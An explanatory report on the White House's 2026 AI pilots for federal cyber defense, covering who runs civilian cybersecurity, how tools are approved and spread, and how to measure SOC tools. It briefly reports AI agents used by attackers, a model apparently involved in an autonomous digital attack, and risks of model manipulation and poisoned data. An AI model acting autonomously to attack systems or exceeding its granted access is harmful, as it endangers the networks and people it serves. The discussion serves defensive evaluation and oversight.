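# The White House's AI Pilots for Federal Cyber Defense

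## What Michael Duffy announced and who runs federal cybersecurity

The White House's AI pilots for federal cyber defense are limited trials of artificial intelligence tools that help civilian agencies (executive-branch agencies outside the military and intelligence services) protect their computer networks. Michael Duffy announced the pilots on 19 February 2026, when he was acting federal chief information security officer, or federal CISO, at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB is the White House office that sets management, budget and information-security policy for federal agencies. In the same speech, Duffy promised closer coordination between agencies during attacks and more decision-making power for each agency's own CISO, the official responsible for its cybersecurity. The purpose was to improve the government's cyber resilience, its ability to keep working through a cyberattack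 and recover from it.

### The speech of 19 February 2026

Duffy spoke at CyberTalks, a half-day conference at the International Spy Museum in Washington. Scoop News Group, which publishes the trade outlets FedScoop and CyberScoop, ran the event. The speakers were military cyber advisers, civilian officials and executives from security companies. Duffy's speech was general. A draft program, CyberTalks' *Agenda*, gave him ten minutes under the title "The 2026 Roadmap for Federal Cybersecurity".

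Duffy first discussed coordination, according to FedScoop's *White House looks to pilot AI, ‘empower CISOs’* (2026). In January he had gathered more than 60 cyber professionals from civilian agencies for a tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through their response to an imagined attack. The group included agency CISOs and the directors of security operations centers (SOCs), the teams that watch an organization's networks and respond to alerts. Duffy concluded that agencies can no longer handle a massive incident by exchanging emails, phone calls and PDF files.

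Duffy said that leaders wanted to "empower the CISO role to make strategic decisions in a moment's notice". He meant both routine decisions, such as those on budgets and strategic plans, and decisions in an emergency. He tied this to a review of redundant or inadequate security products and to greater use of shared services, which one agency runs or buys on behalf of many others. His example of a shared service was Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM), a program that gives agencies security tools, along with dashboards showing what is on their networks and how exposed it is.

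The last item was the pilots, which are limited trials of a tool in one or a few agencies to show whether wider use makes sense. Duffy spoke of trying several AI tools, but in February the pilots were still mostly a statement of intent, and officials were still identifying the "small set" of cybersecurity uses they would cover. He described picking something that might work, testing it, seeing whether it could spread from one agency to the next, and building a longer plan from the results.

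Duffy justified all three proposals by arguing that the major incidents of the past decade had largely shaped existing federal policy, that this policy does not account for the risks of the AI era, and that the government "can't wait for the next crisis" before acting. He had named two such incidents in an earlier speech. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on more than 21 million people. In December 2020 investigators disclosed that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds's network-management software and used it to enter several federal agencies.

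The claim that policy is out of date has some merit. OMB's Circular A-130, a key document on federal information security, was last revised in 2016, the year after the personnel breach and long before agencies adopted AI on a large scale. It is harder to say whether AI calls for new rules or only for agencies to follow the old ones. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, describes two cases drawn from industry reports. In the first, from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into devices. The devices had weak passwords and did not require a second proof of identity, gaps that security policy has addressed for years. The second case, from June 2026, fits Duffy's argument better, because an agency could follow every existing rule on passwords and still be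 exposed to the attack. The attacker used several AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps with little human help) to find new attack techniques in published research and test malicious code against different security products.

Alexandra Seymour, a senior policy official in the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the president, addressed the same audience. According to CyberScoop's *ONCD official says Trump administration aims to bolster AI use for defense* (2026), she promised "rapid implementation" of AI tools that detect, divert and deceive attackers. She also warned that those who deploy AI for defense should not make themselves more vulnerable by "widening the attack surface", which means adding points where an attacker can try to get in. The warning applies directly to the pilots Duffy proposed, because a security tool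 with access to every log and every machine is itself an attractive target.

### What the speech left out

In FedScoop's account, Duffy named no tools, vendors or participating agencies. He gave no budget and no timetable, and he did not say how OMB would judge whether a pilot had succeeded.

Some of this silence is understandable, because officials who were still choosing uses in February could not have listed products, and a public list of defensive tools would also interest attackers. The missing measures of success are more serious. To know whether an AI tool helps its SOC, an agency has to record, before the trial, how long analysts take to deal with an alert and how many real attacks they miss, then compare those figures with the trial results. It also helps to decide in advance how much improvement would justify the cost. None of this requires keeping the product secret. Without these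 steps, officials can describe almost any pilot as promising, and the next agency has little evidence to guide it.

### Who does what

Duffy could announce pilots, but he could not install a tool on another agency's network. The 2014 law on federal information security leaves much of the responsibility for federal cybersecurity with the agencies. Under that law, OMB oversees policy, the Department of Homeland Security helps agencies carry it out, and each agency head is responsible for that agency's own systems.

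| Office or official | Role in civilian cybersecurity |
|---|---|
| OMB | Sets information-security policy for all agencies and reviews their budgets |
| Federal chief information officer (CIO) | Leads OMB's work on information technology across the government |
| Federal CISO | Works within the federal CIO's office, develops cybersecurity policy and oversees how agencies put it into practice |
| CISO Council | Brings the agency CISOs together, with the federal CISO in the chair |
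| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Part of Homeland Security; helps defend agency networks, runs CDM and issues binding operational directives, which civilian agencies must carry out |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Advises the president and coordinates national cyber strategy |
| Agency CIO | Manages the agency's information technology |
| Agency CISO | Runs the agency's security program, usually under the CIO |

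Suppose attackers begin to exploit a flaw in a remote-access product that many agencies use. CISA issues a directive that gives civilian agencies a few days to install the vendor's fix. At one agency, the CISO's staff use their CDM dashboard to find forty machines that run the product, and they ask the CIO to take them out of service overnight. The CIO agrees, the staff install the fix, and the CISO reports back to CISA. But a dozen other agencies miss the deadline because nobody on duty had the authority to interrupt a public service. That policy problem goes to the federal CISO, who can raise it in the CISO Council and draft new OMB guidance. If the response also involved the Justice Department or the intelligence services, the national cyber director would take part.

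Duffy's proposal to strengthen CISOs concerns the step where one official has to ask another before acting, and his proposal on coordination is about the number of offices involved. Congress had already tried to solve the coordination problem once by creating the post of national cyber director, as Frazier (2026) points out in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*. Frazier asks whether the office has the tools to do that job now that AI models have become better at hacking.

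Duffy's career may explain his preference for shared services. According to his official biography, the CIO Council's *Michael Duffy*, he came to OMB from CISA, where he managed a portfolio that included CDM and built the program of cybersecurity directives. He also set up an office there that offers security services to more than one hundred agencies and protects more than four million assets. He had therefore spent years on the same task the pilots now face, getting one tool to work in many agencies that each make their own decisions.

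### From three priorities to a national strategy

The February plans had been developing since September 2025. On 9 September, at the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in Washington, Duffy set out three priorities for the coming year, which he had discussed with the CISO Council. FedScoop's *Acting federal cyber chief outlines his three priorities for the next year* (2025) lists them as enterprise cyber defense, operational resilience, and securing a modern US government.

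He used "enterprise cyber defense" to mean that CISOs should think about software flaws, suppliers and incidents across the whole government as well as in their own agency. "Adversaries don't see agency lines," he said, arguing that attackers look for the gaps between agencies. Operational resilience meant preparing before the next crisis, and he announced that the council would soon hold a tabletop exercise as part of this. AI was one item under securing a modern government, the priority he said least about at this stage, which also covered data handling, the public's dealings with agencies, and post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers).

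Nine days later, Duffy devoted a speech to the subject at FedTalks, another Scoop News Group conference. He announced that his office and the federal CIO were reviewing AI's strengths and limitations. According to CyberScoop's *Agencies increasingly dive into AI for cyber defense, acting federal CISO says* (2025), the review would look at how agencies could adopt AI quickly but with safeguards, assess their existing cyber defenses, and explore uses of AI specific to cybersecurity. One use he mentioned was finding vulnerabilities across very large numbers of systems at once. Duffy also said the government would have to update Circular A-130. In January 2025, President Biden had ordered an update within three years, and President Trump kept the requirement in a June 2025 order, though with fewer instructions about what the update should contain.

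In his September speech, Duffy referred to "successful AI pilots occurring within agencies", so agencies were testing AI well before the February announcement. That announcement added a role for OMB, which would help identify the uses worth testing and try to spread what worked from one agency to another.

In between, the federal CIO, Greg Barbaccia, worked on general uses of AI in government, an effort Duffy called a "federal AI sprint". Duffy told the CyberTalks audience that the sprint had made "positive progress" and that attention was now turning to cybersecurity. FedScoop reported no figures from him to support the claim of progress. Five months after the review began, its visible product was a plan to choose a small number of uses.

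On 6 March 2026 the White House released "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America". Bloomberg Law's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026) gives its six priorities:

- shaping the behavior of adversaries;
- streamlining cyber regulations;
- modernizing federal networks;
- securing critical infrastructure;
- promoting innovation in technology and AI; and
- growing the cyber workforce.

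The pilots fit under the modernization of federal networks and, more loosely, under AI innovation. But defending the government's own networks was a modest part of the seven-page strategy, which also included new incentives for private companies to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, discussed the strategy at a public event on 19 March. The host's summary in Meridian International Center's *Insights@Meridian* (2026) introduced the strategy in terms of partnership with companies and allies, and listed a "whole-of-nation approach" first among the themes.

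On 11 March, a few days after the release of the president's strategy, OMB gathered senior officials at the White House to discuss AI for cyber defense. Participants came from the National Security Council, the national cyber director's office and the departments of Homeland Security, Justice and State. OMB's *Readout of the White House Convening on Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes agencies' adoption of AI security tools as a way to advance the strategy. This made Duffy's plan part of presidential policy, which it had not been when he announced it in February.

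### Who holds the posts in December 2026

Several of the people who led this work in February have since left. Barbaccia left at the end of August 2026 and returned to Palantir, a data-analytics company. In early September, *TMF adds new board members from DOJ, EPA, GSA, OMB* (Will, 2026) reported that his exit had left an empty seat on the board of the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for agency technology projects. The article identifies Thomas Flagg as OMB's deputy federal CIO. In late September, *EPA CIO Carter Farmer picked to be the new federal CIO* (Will and Alder, 2026) cited several unnamed sources who said the White House had chosen Carter Farmer, CIO of the Environmental Protection Agency, to succeed Barbaccia. OMB had not commented when the article was published, but Barbaccia welcomed the choice on the record.

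Farmer's earlier remarks suggest some sympathy with reusing what works. In June he told agencies they did not need to be trailblazers on something other agencies had already done twenty times. He has also warned that many problems do not need AI.

Duffy became acting federal CISO at the end of the Biden administration and stayed on under President Trump, according to FedScoop's *Mike Duffy*. He still had the title on 5 August 2026, when he told a conference in Las Vegas that "the next decade of policy can't be on the heels of some major incident" (Claims Journal, *AI Risks Require Tougher Cyber Defenses, Top US Officials Warn*, 2026). There is no known announcement since then of his departure or a permanent appointment, so he may well remain in the post, but this is unconfirmed as of December.

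The national cyber director's office has changed more. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Top White House cyber policy official to soon depart* (2026) reported that Seymour expected to leave within a week. Cairncross followed in November. *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026) attributed his loss of favor to clashes with other officials over AI security. The president chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's CIO, to replace him (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*). Until the Senate confirms Davies, Jay Clayton will run the office on top of his intelligence and AI duties, according to *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

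CISA had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director when President Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, Palantir's security chief, in November. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*, described an agency that was rebuilding after workforce cuts. The cuts also affected its AI work. In May, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that CISA had never replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and had not received early access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, though other agencies had. OMB can start a pilot without a permanent director at CISA, but spreading a successful tool would be harder without one, because CISA runs CDM, the most obvious existing channel for distributing a security product across agencies.

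## How the AI pilots are chosen, approved and extended to other agencies

A new cyber defense tool goes through roughly five stages before civilian agencies use it widely. Officials find a task that might suit AI, one agency tests a product on it, a senior official accepts the security risk, the agency buys the product, and other agencies adopt it. The order varies. Approval often comes before the test, because a tool needs some form of security approval before it handles live agency data, and sometimes the agency already owns the product.

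### From office chatbots to cyber defense

The cyber pilots follow the "federal AI sprint", in which Greg Barbaccia's office pushed agencies to adopt AI for general work. The sprint dealt mainly with chatbots and the large language models (LLMs) behind them, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text. According to FedScoop's *Federal CIO Greg Barbaccia on AI-ready federal talent*, agencies reported over 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, and Barbaccia expected that number to double. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* cites Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, as saying that in 2025 more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees.

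These figures measure access and are weak evidence of benefit. An employee with a chatbot license may save an hour a day or never use the chatbot. Weak evidence hardly matters for drafting letters, because a poor draft wastes a few minutes. Cyber uses need stronger evidence, because a security tool that wrongly dismisses an alert can leave an intruder in the network for months.

There are no known published criteria for choosing the "small set" of cyber uses that Duffy mentioned in February. CISA's own approach gives some idea of how an agency might choose. In November 2025 its CIO, Bob Costello, said that before automating a process he asks what would happen if staff simply stopped doing it, and that the answer is often "nothing". MeriTalk's *CISA Looks to Expand AI Use to Speed Testing, Streamline Security* lists the uses he had in mind:

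- faster penetration testing, in which an agency's own testers attack a system to find its weaknesses;
- more automated installation of software fixes on low-risk systems; and
- diagrams of the routes an attacker could take through a network.

Starting with low-risk systems makes sense for software fixes, because a fix that breaks something there does limited damage.

### The White House meeting of 11 March 2026

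Three weeks after Duffy's speech, OMB's Office of the Federal CIO and the CISO Council hosted agency security leaders and technology companies at the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next door to the White House. Senior officials from the White House and three departments led the discussion. OMB did not name the companies.

Staff from a handful of agencies described how they already use AI for security. Many agencies rely on commercial products with AI built in, while some use AI to improve tools they have developed themselves over many years. The companies then demonstrated three kinds of tool:

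- continuous event monitoring, which watches records of activity on a network and raises alerts;
- threat hunting and incident response, which means searching for intruders that no alert has caught and then containing them; and
- digital forensics and investigations, which reconstruct an attacker's actions from the traces left on machines.

OMB published six takeaways from the discussion:

- Agencies still have uneven basic defenses, and this limits what AI can do for them. The gaps include incomplete lists of their own machines, weak control of user identities, and unfinished work on "zero trust", the practice of checking every request for access even when it comes from inside the network.
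- AI has to work with data that stays in many separate agencies, because a single central store will not be enough.
- New tools must fit into old and mixed systems.
- AI is often most effective when it strengthens human operators, who still provide oversight and direction.
- Agencies need faster ways to buy tools and approve their security.
- AI brings new weaknesses, such as manipulation of the model, corrupted data, and "drift", in which a model gets worse as conditions change. Agencies therefore need more testing and continuous monitoring.

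Faster approval conflicts with more testing unless agencies find quicker ways to test. Basic defenses also affect how far a successful pilot can spread. A tool may do well at an agency that knows every machine on its network but fail at one that has lost track of a third of them. If OMB runs its pilots only in well-prepared agencies, the results will look better than most other agencies can expect.

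A vendor's demonstration is also weak evidence, because the vendor usually chooses the data and the attack, but it can help officials decide what to test. OMB gave no performance figures for the tools demonstrated.

### How a tool gets its authority to operate

Before a system runs on an agency's network, a senior official must accept its security risk in writing. This decision is the authority to operate, or ATO. The steps come from the Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Suppose an agency wants to try an AI tool that ranks the alerts reaching its SOC:

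1. The project team names the official who will decide and defines the system's boundary, meaning the servers, data and outside services that belong to it.
2. The team rates the system as low, moderate or high impact, according to the harm that would follow if someone stole its data, altered it or made the system unavailable. A tool that reads records from the whole agency would probably rate at least moderate.
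3. The team selects security controls from a NIST catalog. They cover matters such as who can log in, how the system encrypts data and what activity it records.
4. Engineers put the controls in place and describe them in a security plan.
5. An assessor tests the controls and lists the weaknesses, and the team sets dates for fixing them.
6. The official reads the results and then approves the system, approves it with conditions, or refuses.
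7. Staff monitor the system for as long as it runs and report any changes.

The last step of this process is harder for AI products, because a vendor may replace the model inside a product every few months. The new model can behave differently even though the logins and encryption stay the same. A major change typically triggers a new assessment, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by Brookings, a Washington research institute. An agency that treats each new model as a major change will repeat much of the review several times a year, but one that treats new models as routine updates may run a model that nobody there has assessed.

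*Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026) reports criticism that the ATO process and its framework are slow, duplicative and ineffective. It covers the military, whose delays may differ from those of civilian agencies, but both use the same basic framework.

The faster route discussed in March was continuous ATO, in which the official approves both the system and a way of monitoring and changing it. Software checks the security controls automatically, and the approval stays in force as long as the results remain within agreed limits. GovCIO Media's *Continuous ATO Energizes Federal Cybersecurity Efforts* describes agencies exploring this approach because one-time sign-offs no longer manage risk effectively.

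Continuous ATO works well for controls that a machine can check, such as whether a server has the latest fixes. It is harder to detect automatically that an AI tool has started to miss attacks. An agency could test for this by running the same set of known attacks past the tool after every model update and counting how many it catches.

### Shared approval for cloud services

Many AI products are cloud services, which run on the provider's computers. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews the security of these services so that agencies can reuse the evidence. Each agency still issues its own ATO for the way it will use the service.

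The traditional FedRAMP process required the provider to assemble a large package of evidence at the start, usually with an agency sponsor. A newer process, FedRAMP 20x, is meant to be faster. According to Brookings, it aims to remove the need for a sponsor and for a separate government version of the product. *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification* (Bennet, 2026) reported that FedRAMP finalized the rules in June 2026.

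In November, Perplexity, which makes an AI search service, became the first company to gain "Class C" certification through the full new process. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) describes Class C as the closest equivalent to the old "moderate" level. FedRAMP said more certifications were coming. The new route is open to AI companies, but one certification is not enough to show how much time it will save makers of security tools.

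Shared approval can also bring a new model into government quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available to agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had FedRAMP authorization. Only weeks earlier, one of the models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack, according to *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026). FedRAMP mainly covers how a provider protects its service and its customers' data. An agency that plans to give a model access to security systems also needs a separate test of how the model behaves with that access.

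### OMB's rules on using and buying AI

OMB's main policy on AI use is Memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the operators and provide a way to appeal.

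A high-impact pilot is exempt from these minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and meets other conditions, though agencies should still apply the practices "where practicable". FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had listed a license-plate tool as operational since September 2025. In July 2026 the agency relabeled the tool a pilot, without explanation, and removed the information on how it managed the tool's risks.

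An agency's chief AI officer can also waive an individual practice after deciding in writing that it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report each waiver within 30 days and publish a summary.

Most cyber defense tools probably fall outside the high-impact category, since they advise an analyst on which alert to read first. A tool that could shut down a benefits system on its own would be more likely to qualify. Under the Biden administration's similar rules, CISA placed none of its seven reported AI uses in the categories that required extra safeguards. The ATO is therefore the main safeguard for ordinary cyber pilots.

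When a large agency buys the tool, its CIO must review and approve the contract. OMB's *Reinforcing Transparency Accountability and Oversight of Federal Technology* (2026) restates that the law requires this for every information technology contract at these agencies. In its April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, OMB told agencies to avoid dependence on a single vendor and to prevent vendors from training public AI products on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent.

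The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many agencies use, added a contract clause on AI around the end of September 2026. It issued the clause as a "deviation", an exception to the standard purchasing regulations. In *‘Hallelujah’*, Will (2026) found that some commenters on earlier drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

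OMB has moved away from uniform rules for software security. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) makes each agency head responsible for the products on that agency's network and ends the requirement to collect a security attestation from every software vendor. Agencies may still request attestations, and they have more freedom to decide whether to require a list of a product's components, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026).

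This flexibility may help an agency start a pilot quickly, but it could also make the pilot harder to extend, because a second agency may want evidence that the first never collected. The loss is limited, since an attestation is only the vendor's own statement about its practices. But if OMB wants tools to move between agencies, agreeing on a common set of evidence for the pilots would help.

### Whether the checks take too long

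At an event in mid-2026, Nick Polk, OMB's branch director for federal cybersecurity, said compliance requirements were still keeping agencies from getting advanced AI defenses when they needed them. He said OMB was working with agency CIOs to "root out all those compliance bottlenecks", according to MeriTalk. At the same event, Todd Hemmen, an official in the FBI's Cyber Division, cited data from the security company Palo Alto Networks showing that in the fastest intrusions, the time between an attacker's first access and the theft of data had fallen from days to minutes.

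Hemmen's figure supports the case for automated defense, because no human team can investigate and respond within a few minutes every time. It is weaker support for shortening any particular review. MeriTalk's report of the event gives no figures from Polk on how long approvals take or which requirements delay them, so it is hard to know how much of the delay is unnecessary.

There are good reasons to keep the checks. Alexandra Seymour warned in February that defensive tools can give attackers new ways in. A response tool may need the power to disconnect machines, which adds to that danger. The SolarWinds attackers got in through software that agencies already trusted.

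In the same case, a careful review at the time of purchase would not have found the malicious code, because it arrived in an update. This favors checks that continue after approval and gives little reason to remove them. Agencies could probably save time best by cutting duplicated work, such as a second agency rewriting evidence that the first has already produced. Tests of what a tool can reach, and what it does with that access, are worth the delay.

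### Getting from one agency to many

Even a successful, approved pilot can stall for lack of money. Agencies start preparing a budget about a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, and Brookings notes that AI can change so quickly that a pilot may be obsolete before it is expanded. The Technology Modernization Fund offers money outside this cycle and has supported more than 60 projects at 34 agencies, but applicants must submit detailed multiyear plans and generally have to repay the money.

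In 2025 the average large agency reported 211 uses of AI, while the average small agency reported five. Part of the difference reflects their size and missions, but small agencies also have fewer people to run a trial or assess a vendor's claims, so they stand to gain the most from another agency's results. GSA's OneGov program negotiates software prices for the whole government, which can spare small agencies a separate negotiation, but they still have to configure the tool and train staff to use it.

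The inventories also suggest that agencies often bring in a contractor when they move a project from trial to regular use. Contractors had a part in 72 percent of fully deployed uses, while in-house development and contracting are about equally common among projects not yet deployed. Brookings suggests that agencies may struggle to scale what they build themselves, or that newer projects may rely more on in-house staff. If the first explanation is right, an agency that builds its own cyber tool should plan early for who will maintain it at other agencies.

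### Which cyber pilots are on the public record

Civilian agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. The latest full set, from 2025, covers 41 agencies. Nearly 60 percent of the uses with a reported stage were pilots or had not yet been deployed. ExecutiveGov lists detecting unusual behavior in cybersecurity among the emerging uses.

The inventories are a poor guide to cyber pilots, however. OMB lets agencies report some widely used kinds of commercial AI in bulk, including AI for "managing or implementing security controls", planning travel routes and scheduling meetings. An agency can therefore disclose that it uses AI for cybersecurity without describing any specific tool. The Department of Energy publishes a separate bulk inventory with estimated license numbers for each category, but readers cannot learn from a license count what the software does or whether it works.

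Individual entries typically have one-sentence descriptions that lack the context needed to understand a system's purpose, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026). OMB's form has fields for the expected benefits of each use, the start date of a pilot and whether the system has an ATO, but none for measured benefits. An agency could therefore complete every field without showing whether its pilot had succeeded.

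Agencies' AI inventories can also contain mistakes. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that Homeland Security's inventory listed two AI systems for cybersecurity, one of which officials said was not AI. The department later made named managers responsible for checking entries, and GAO closed the related recommendation as implemented. The department's January 2026 inventory listed 238 uses of AI, 86 of them for law enforcement, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

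CISA has given the most detail about its own tools. In December 2024 it described a system, already in operation, that searches for unusual patterns in network traffic to and from agencies for its security operations center. A second tool, at the earliest stage of development, was meant to help analysts take apart malicious code.

In May 2026 Tammy Barbour, CISA's acting chief of application management, said that AI automation was helping analysts sort threats "very fast", but she also described the agency as "in our infancy". CyberScoop's *CISA boasts AI automation improvements to threat analysis, mission support* (2026) gives no figures for the improvement. In July, three unnamed sources said CISA was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws in government code, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). Paganini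 (2026), in *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code*, said CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team was doing the work. CISA had not commented.

| Use of AI at CISA | Latest known stage | Known public results | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding unusual network traffic | In operation, December 2024 | None | CISA |
| Analyzing malicious code | Early development, December 2024 | None | CISA |
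| Faster penetration tests and automated software fixes | Planned, November 2025 | None | MeriTalk |
| Sorting threats for SOC analysts | In use, May 2026 | Officials report faster work, without figures | CyberScoop |
| Searching government code with Mythos | In use, July 2026, according to unnamed sources | None | Insurance Journal |

None of these uses is known to be in the small set Duffy announced. Agencies may well have other uses, since they can withhold sensitive entries. No measured results from an OMB cyber pilot are known as of December 2026.

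### CISA's earlier pilot, 2023–2024

An earlier federal pilot tested a clear question, whether AI could help find and fix vulnerabilities in important government systems. In October 2023 President Biden ordered Homeland Security to run the pilot. CISA ran it from late 2023 to early 2024 and prepared a report, which the department was to deliver to the White House on 26 July 2024.

CISA asked whether products that use AI, including LLMs, detect vulnerabilities better than products without it. According to CISA's *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection*, the team chose a task whose accuracy it could clearly define and test. It also chose part of a service that CISA already offered, so that the lessons would apply to real work. The team focused on newer kinds of product and included only those available by the end of 2023.

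CISA used the tools during security assessments of other agencies' networks and also tested them in a controlled environment. The combination is useful because a controlled test can include known flaws, so testers can count how many a tool misses, while use on a real network shows whether the tool works with old software, odd configurations and busy staff.

CISA reached three conclusions:

- AI worked best as an addition to existing tools, and CISA advised against using it to replace them.
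- In some cases analysts needed a substantial amount of time to learn a new tool, for an improvement that might be negligible.
- Some tools behaved unpredictably, in ways that were difficult to troubleshoot.

The conclusions about performance are now out of date, because the models of 2026 are far better at finding flaws than those of 2023. CISA's reported use of Mythos suggests that the agency's view has changed too. The finding about learning time is less dated, since a more capable model can still be part of a product that takes weeks to learn.

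CISA's public summary omits error rates, hours of work, costs and product names. Another agency reading it in 2024 would have learned to be cautious, but could not have worked out whether a particular tool was worth buying.

### What a pilot must record

To justify extending a tool, an agency needs to measure performance before the trial, performance with and without the tool under similar conditions, error rates, staff time and cost. Error rates are the easiest to misread because few of the alerts that reach a security operations center are real attacks.

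A hypothetical security operations center receives 20,000 alerts in a month, 40 of them from real attacks. An AI tool marks 2,000 alerts as urgent and closes the other 18,000. The urgent group includes 36 of the 40 alerts from real attacks, so the tool has missed four.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in alerts that analysts read | 18,000 ÷ 20,000 | 90% |
| Share of alerts the tool judged correctly | (36 + 17,996) ÷ 20,000 | 90.2% |
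| Share of urgent alerts that were false alarms | 1,964 ÷ 2,000 | 98.2% |
| Share of real attacks missed | 4 ÷ 40 | 10% |

The share of attacks missed is a much more informative measure of the tool than its accuracy or how much work it saves. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the tool cuts the workload by 90 percent and is right 90 percent of the time, but a program that closed every alert without checking it would be right 99.8 percent of the time and would miss every attack. The share missed still has to be compared with what analysts missed before they had the tool. If overworked analysts had been missing eight attacks in 40, the tool is an improvement, but if they had been missing two, it has made the agency less safe.

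An agency can test a tool by running it in the background for a few weeks while analysts handle the same alerts without seeing its answers, then comparing the tool's decision with the analysts' on every alert. This is better than comparing figures from before and after the tool is introduced, which can mislead because attackers may be busier in one month than in the next. After the background test, the agency can give the tool to some shifts, chosen at random, and withhold it from others to see whether analysts start to trust it too much.

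Missed attacks are hard to count because nobody noticed them. Rereading a random sample of closed alerts will not help much. In the example, a sample of 500 from the 18,000 closed alerts would have only about a one in ten chance of including any of the four missed attacks. The agency's own testers should therefore run harmless simulated attacks and count how many the tool catches.

The test also needs enough simulated attacks. If a tool catches all 40, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 7 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. It would have to catch about 300 in a row to show that the rate is below 1 percent. The simulated attacks also need to resemble the ones the agency expects to face, including new techniques.

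Staff time should include the minutes saved on each alert and the time spent on training, checking the tool's answers and dealing with its failures. The cost should cover the license, charges for using the model, connection to existing systems and security approval. If the vendor's engineers help the first agency for free, it should record their hours too, because the next agency will probably have to pay for them.

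The second agency should repeat a short version of the test on its own network before it relies on the tool, because its systems and the quality of its records will differ from the first agency's. If the tool misses many more attacks there, the agency can find out why before it signs a long contract.

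## What AI does in monitoring, threat hunting and forensics, and how well

Companies demonstrated three kinds of AI tools at OMB's March meeting: monitoring, threat hunting and forensics. The AI in any of these tools can be an anomaly detector, an assistant that answers questions, or an agent that investigates an alert by itself. These make different mistakes, so a buyer needs to know which of them a product contains.

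### Anomaly detectors, assistants and agents

An anomaly detector learns from past records what is normal for each account or machine, then scores new activity by how far it departs from that pattern. If an employee always logs in from the same laptop during office hours, a login from an unknown machine at 3 a.m. gets a high score and raises an alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) explains that such a system follows a fixed procedure and does not look for more evidence when a case is unclear. In this case, an analyst has to find out whether the employee was traveling.

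An assistant is an LLM that answers an analyst's questions, such as what a suspicious command would do. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes a ten-month study of 45 analysts who used GPT-4 mainly to make sense of commands, scripts and logs, but made the decisions themselves.

An agent carries out the investigation. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe one that they built for the SOC of a large university. A typical case runs as follows:

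1. The agent reads an alert, for example about a connection to a suspicious internet address.
2. It checks the address with services that track malicious sites.
3. It searches the university's logs for the internal network address that made the connection.
4. It looks up which device was using that address at the time, and who owns the device.
5. It writes a report with a verdict, a recommended action and screenshots of the evidence.

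The LLM chooses each search after reading the result of the previous one. This agent could read data but not change anything, and an analyst made the final decision on every case.

In many products, an anomaly detector raises alerts and an agent investigates them. An agent that works only from alerts cannot find an attack that the detector never flagged.

### Continuous event monitoring

A monitoring tool takes in records of logins, running programs and network connections, ideally with lists of who uses which device. Rules and anomaly detectors pick out suspicious events and group those involving the same account or machine into an alert. An LLM or agent may then read the alert and close it or pass it to an analyst. The analyst receives a shorter list of alerts, usually with a verdict and the evidence for it.

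Attacks are so rare that even a very good detector produces mostly false alerts. In this hypothetical example, an agency records 1,000,000 events a day, and 10 of them are malicious. The detector catches 99 percent of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. An AI filter then removes 90 percent of the false alerts and 5 percent of the true ones.

| Stage | Malicious | Harmless | Share that is malicious |
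|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Alerts from the detector | 9.9 | about 1,000 | about 1% |
| Alerts left after the AI filter | 9.4 | about 100 | about 9% |

At ten minutes an alert, analysts would need 168 hours a day, or 21 eight-hour shifts, to read the detector's output. The filter cuts this to about 18 hours, but it also removes one real attack roughly every two days, in addition to the one that the detector misses every ten days.

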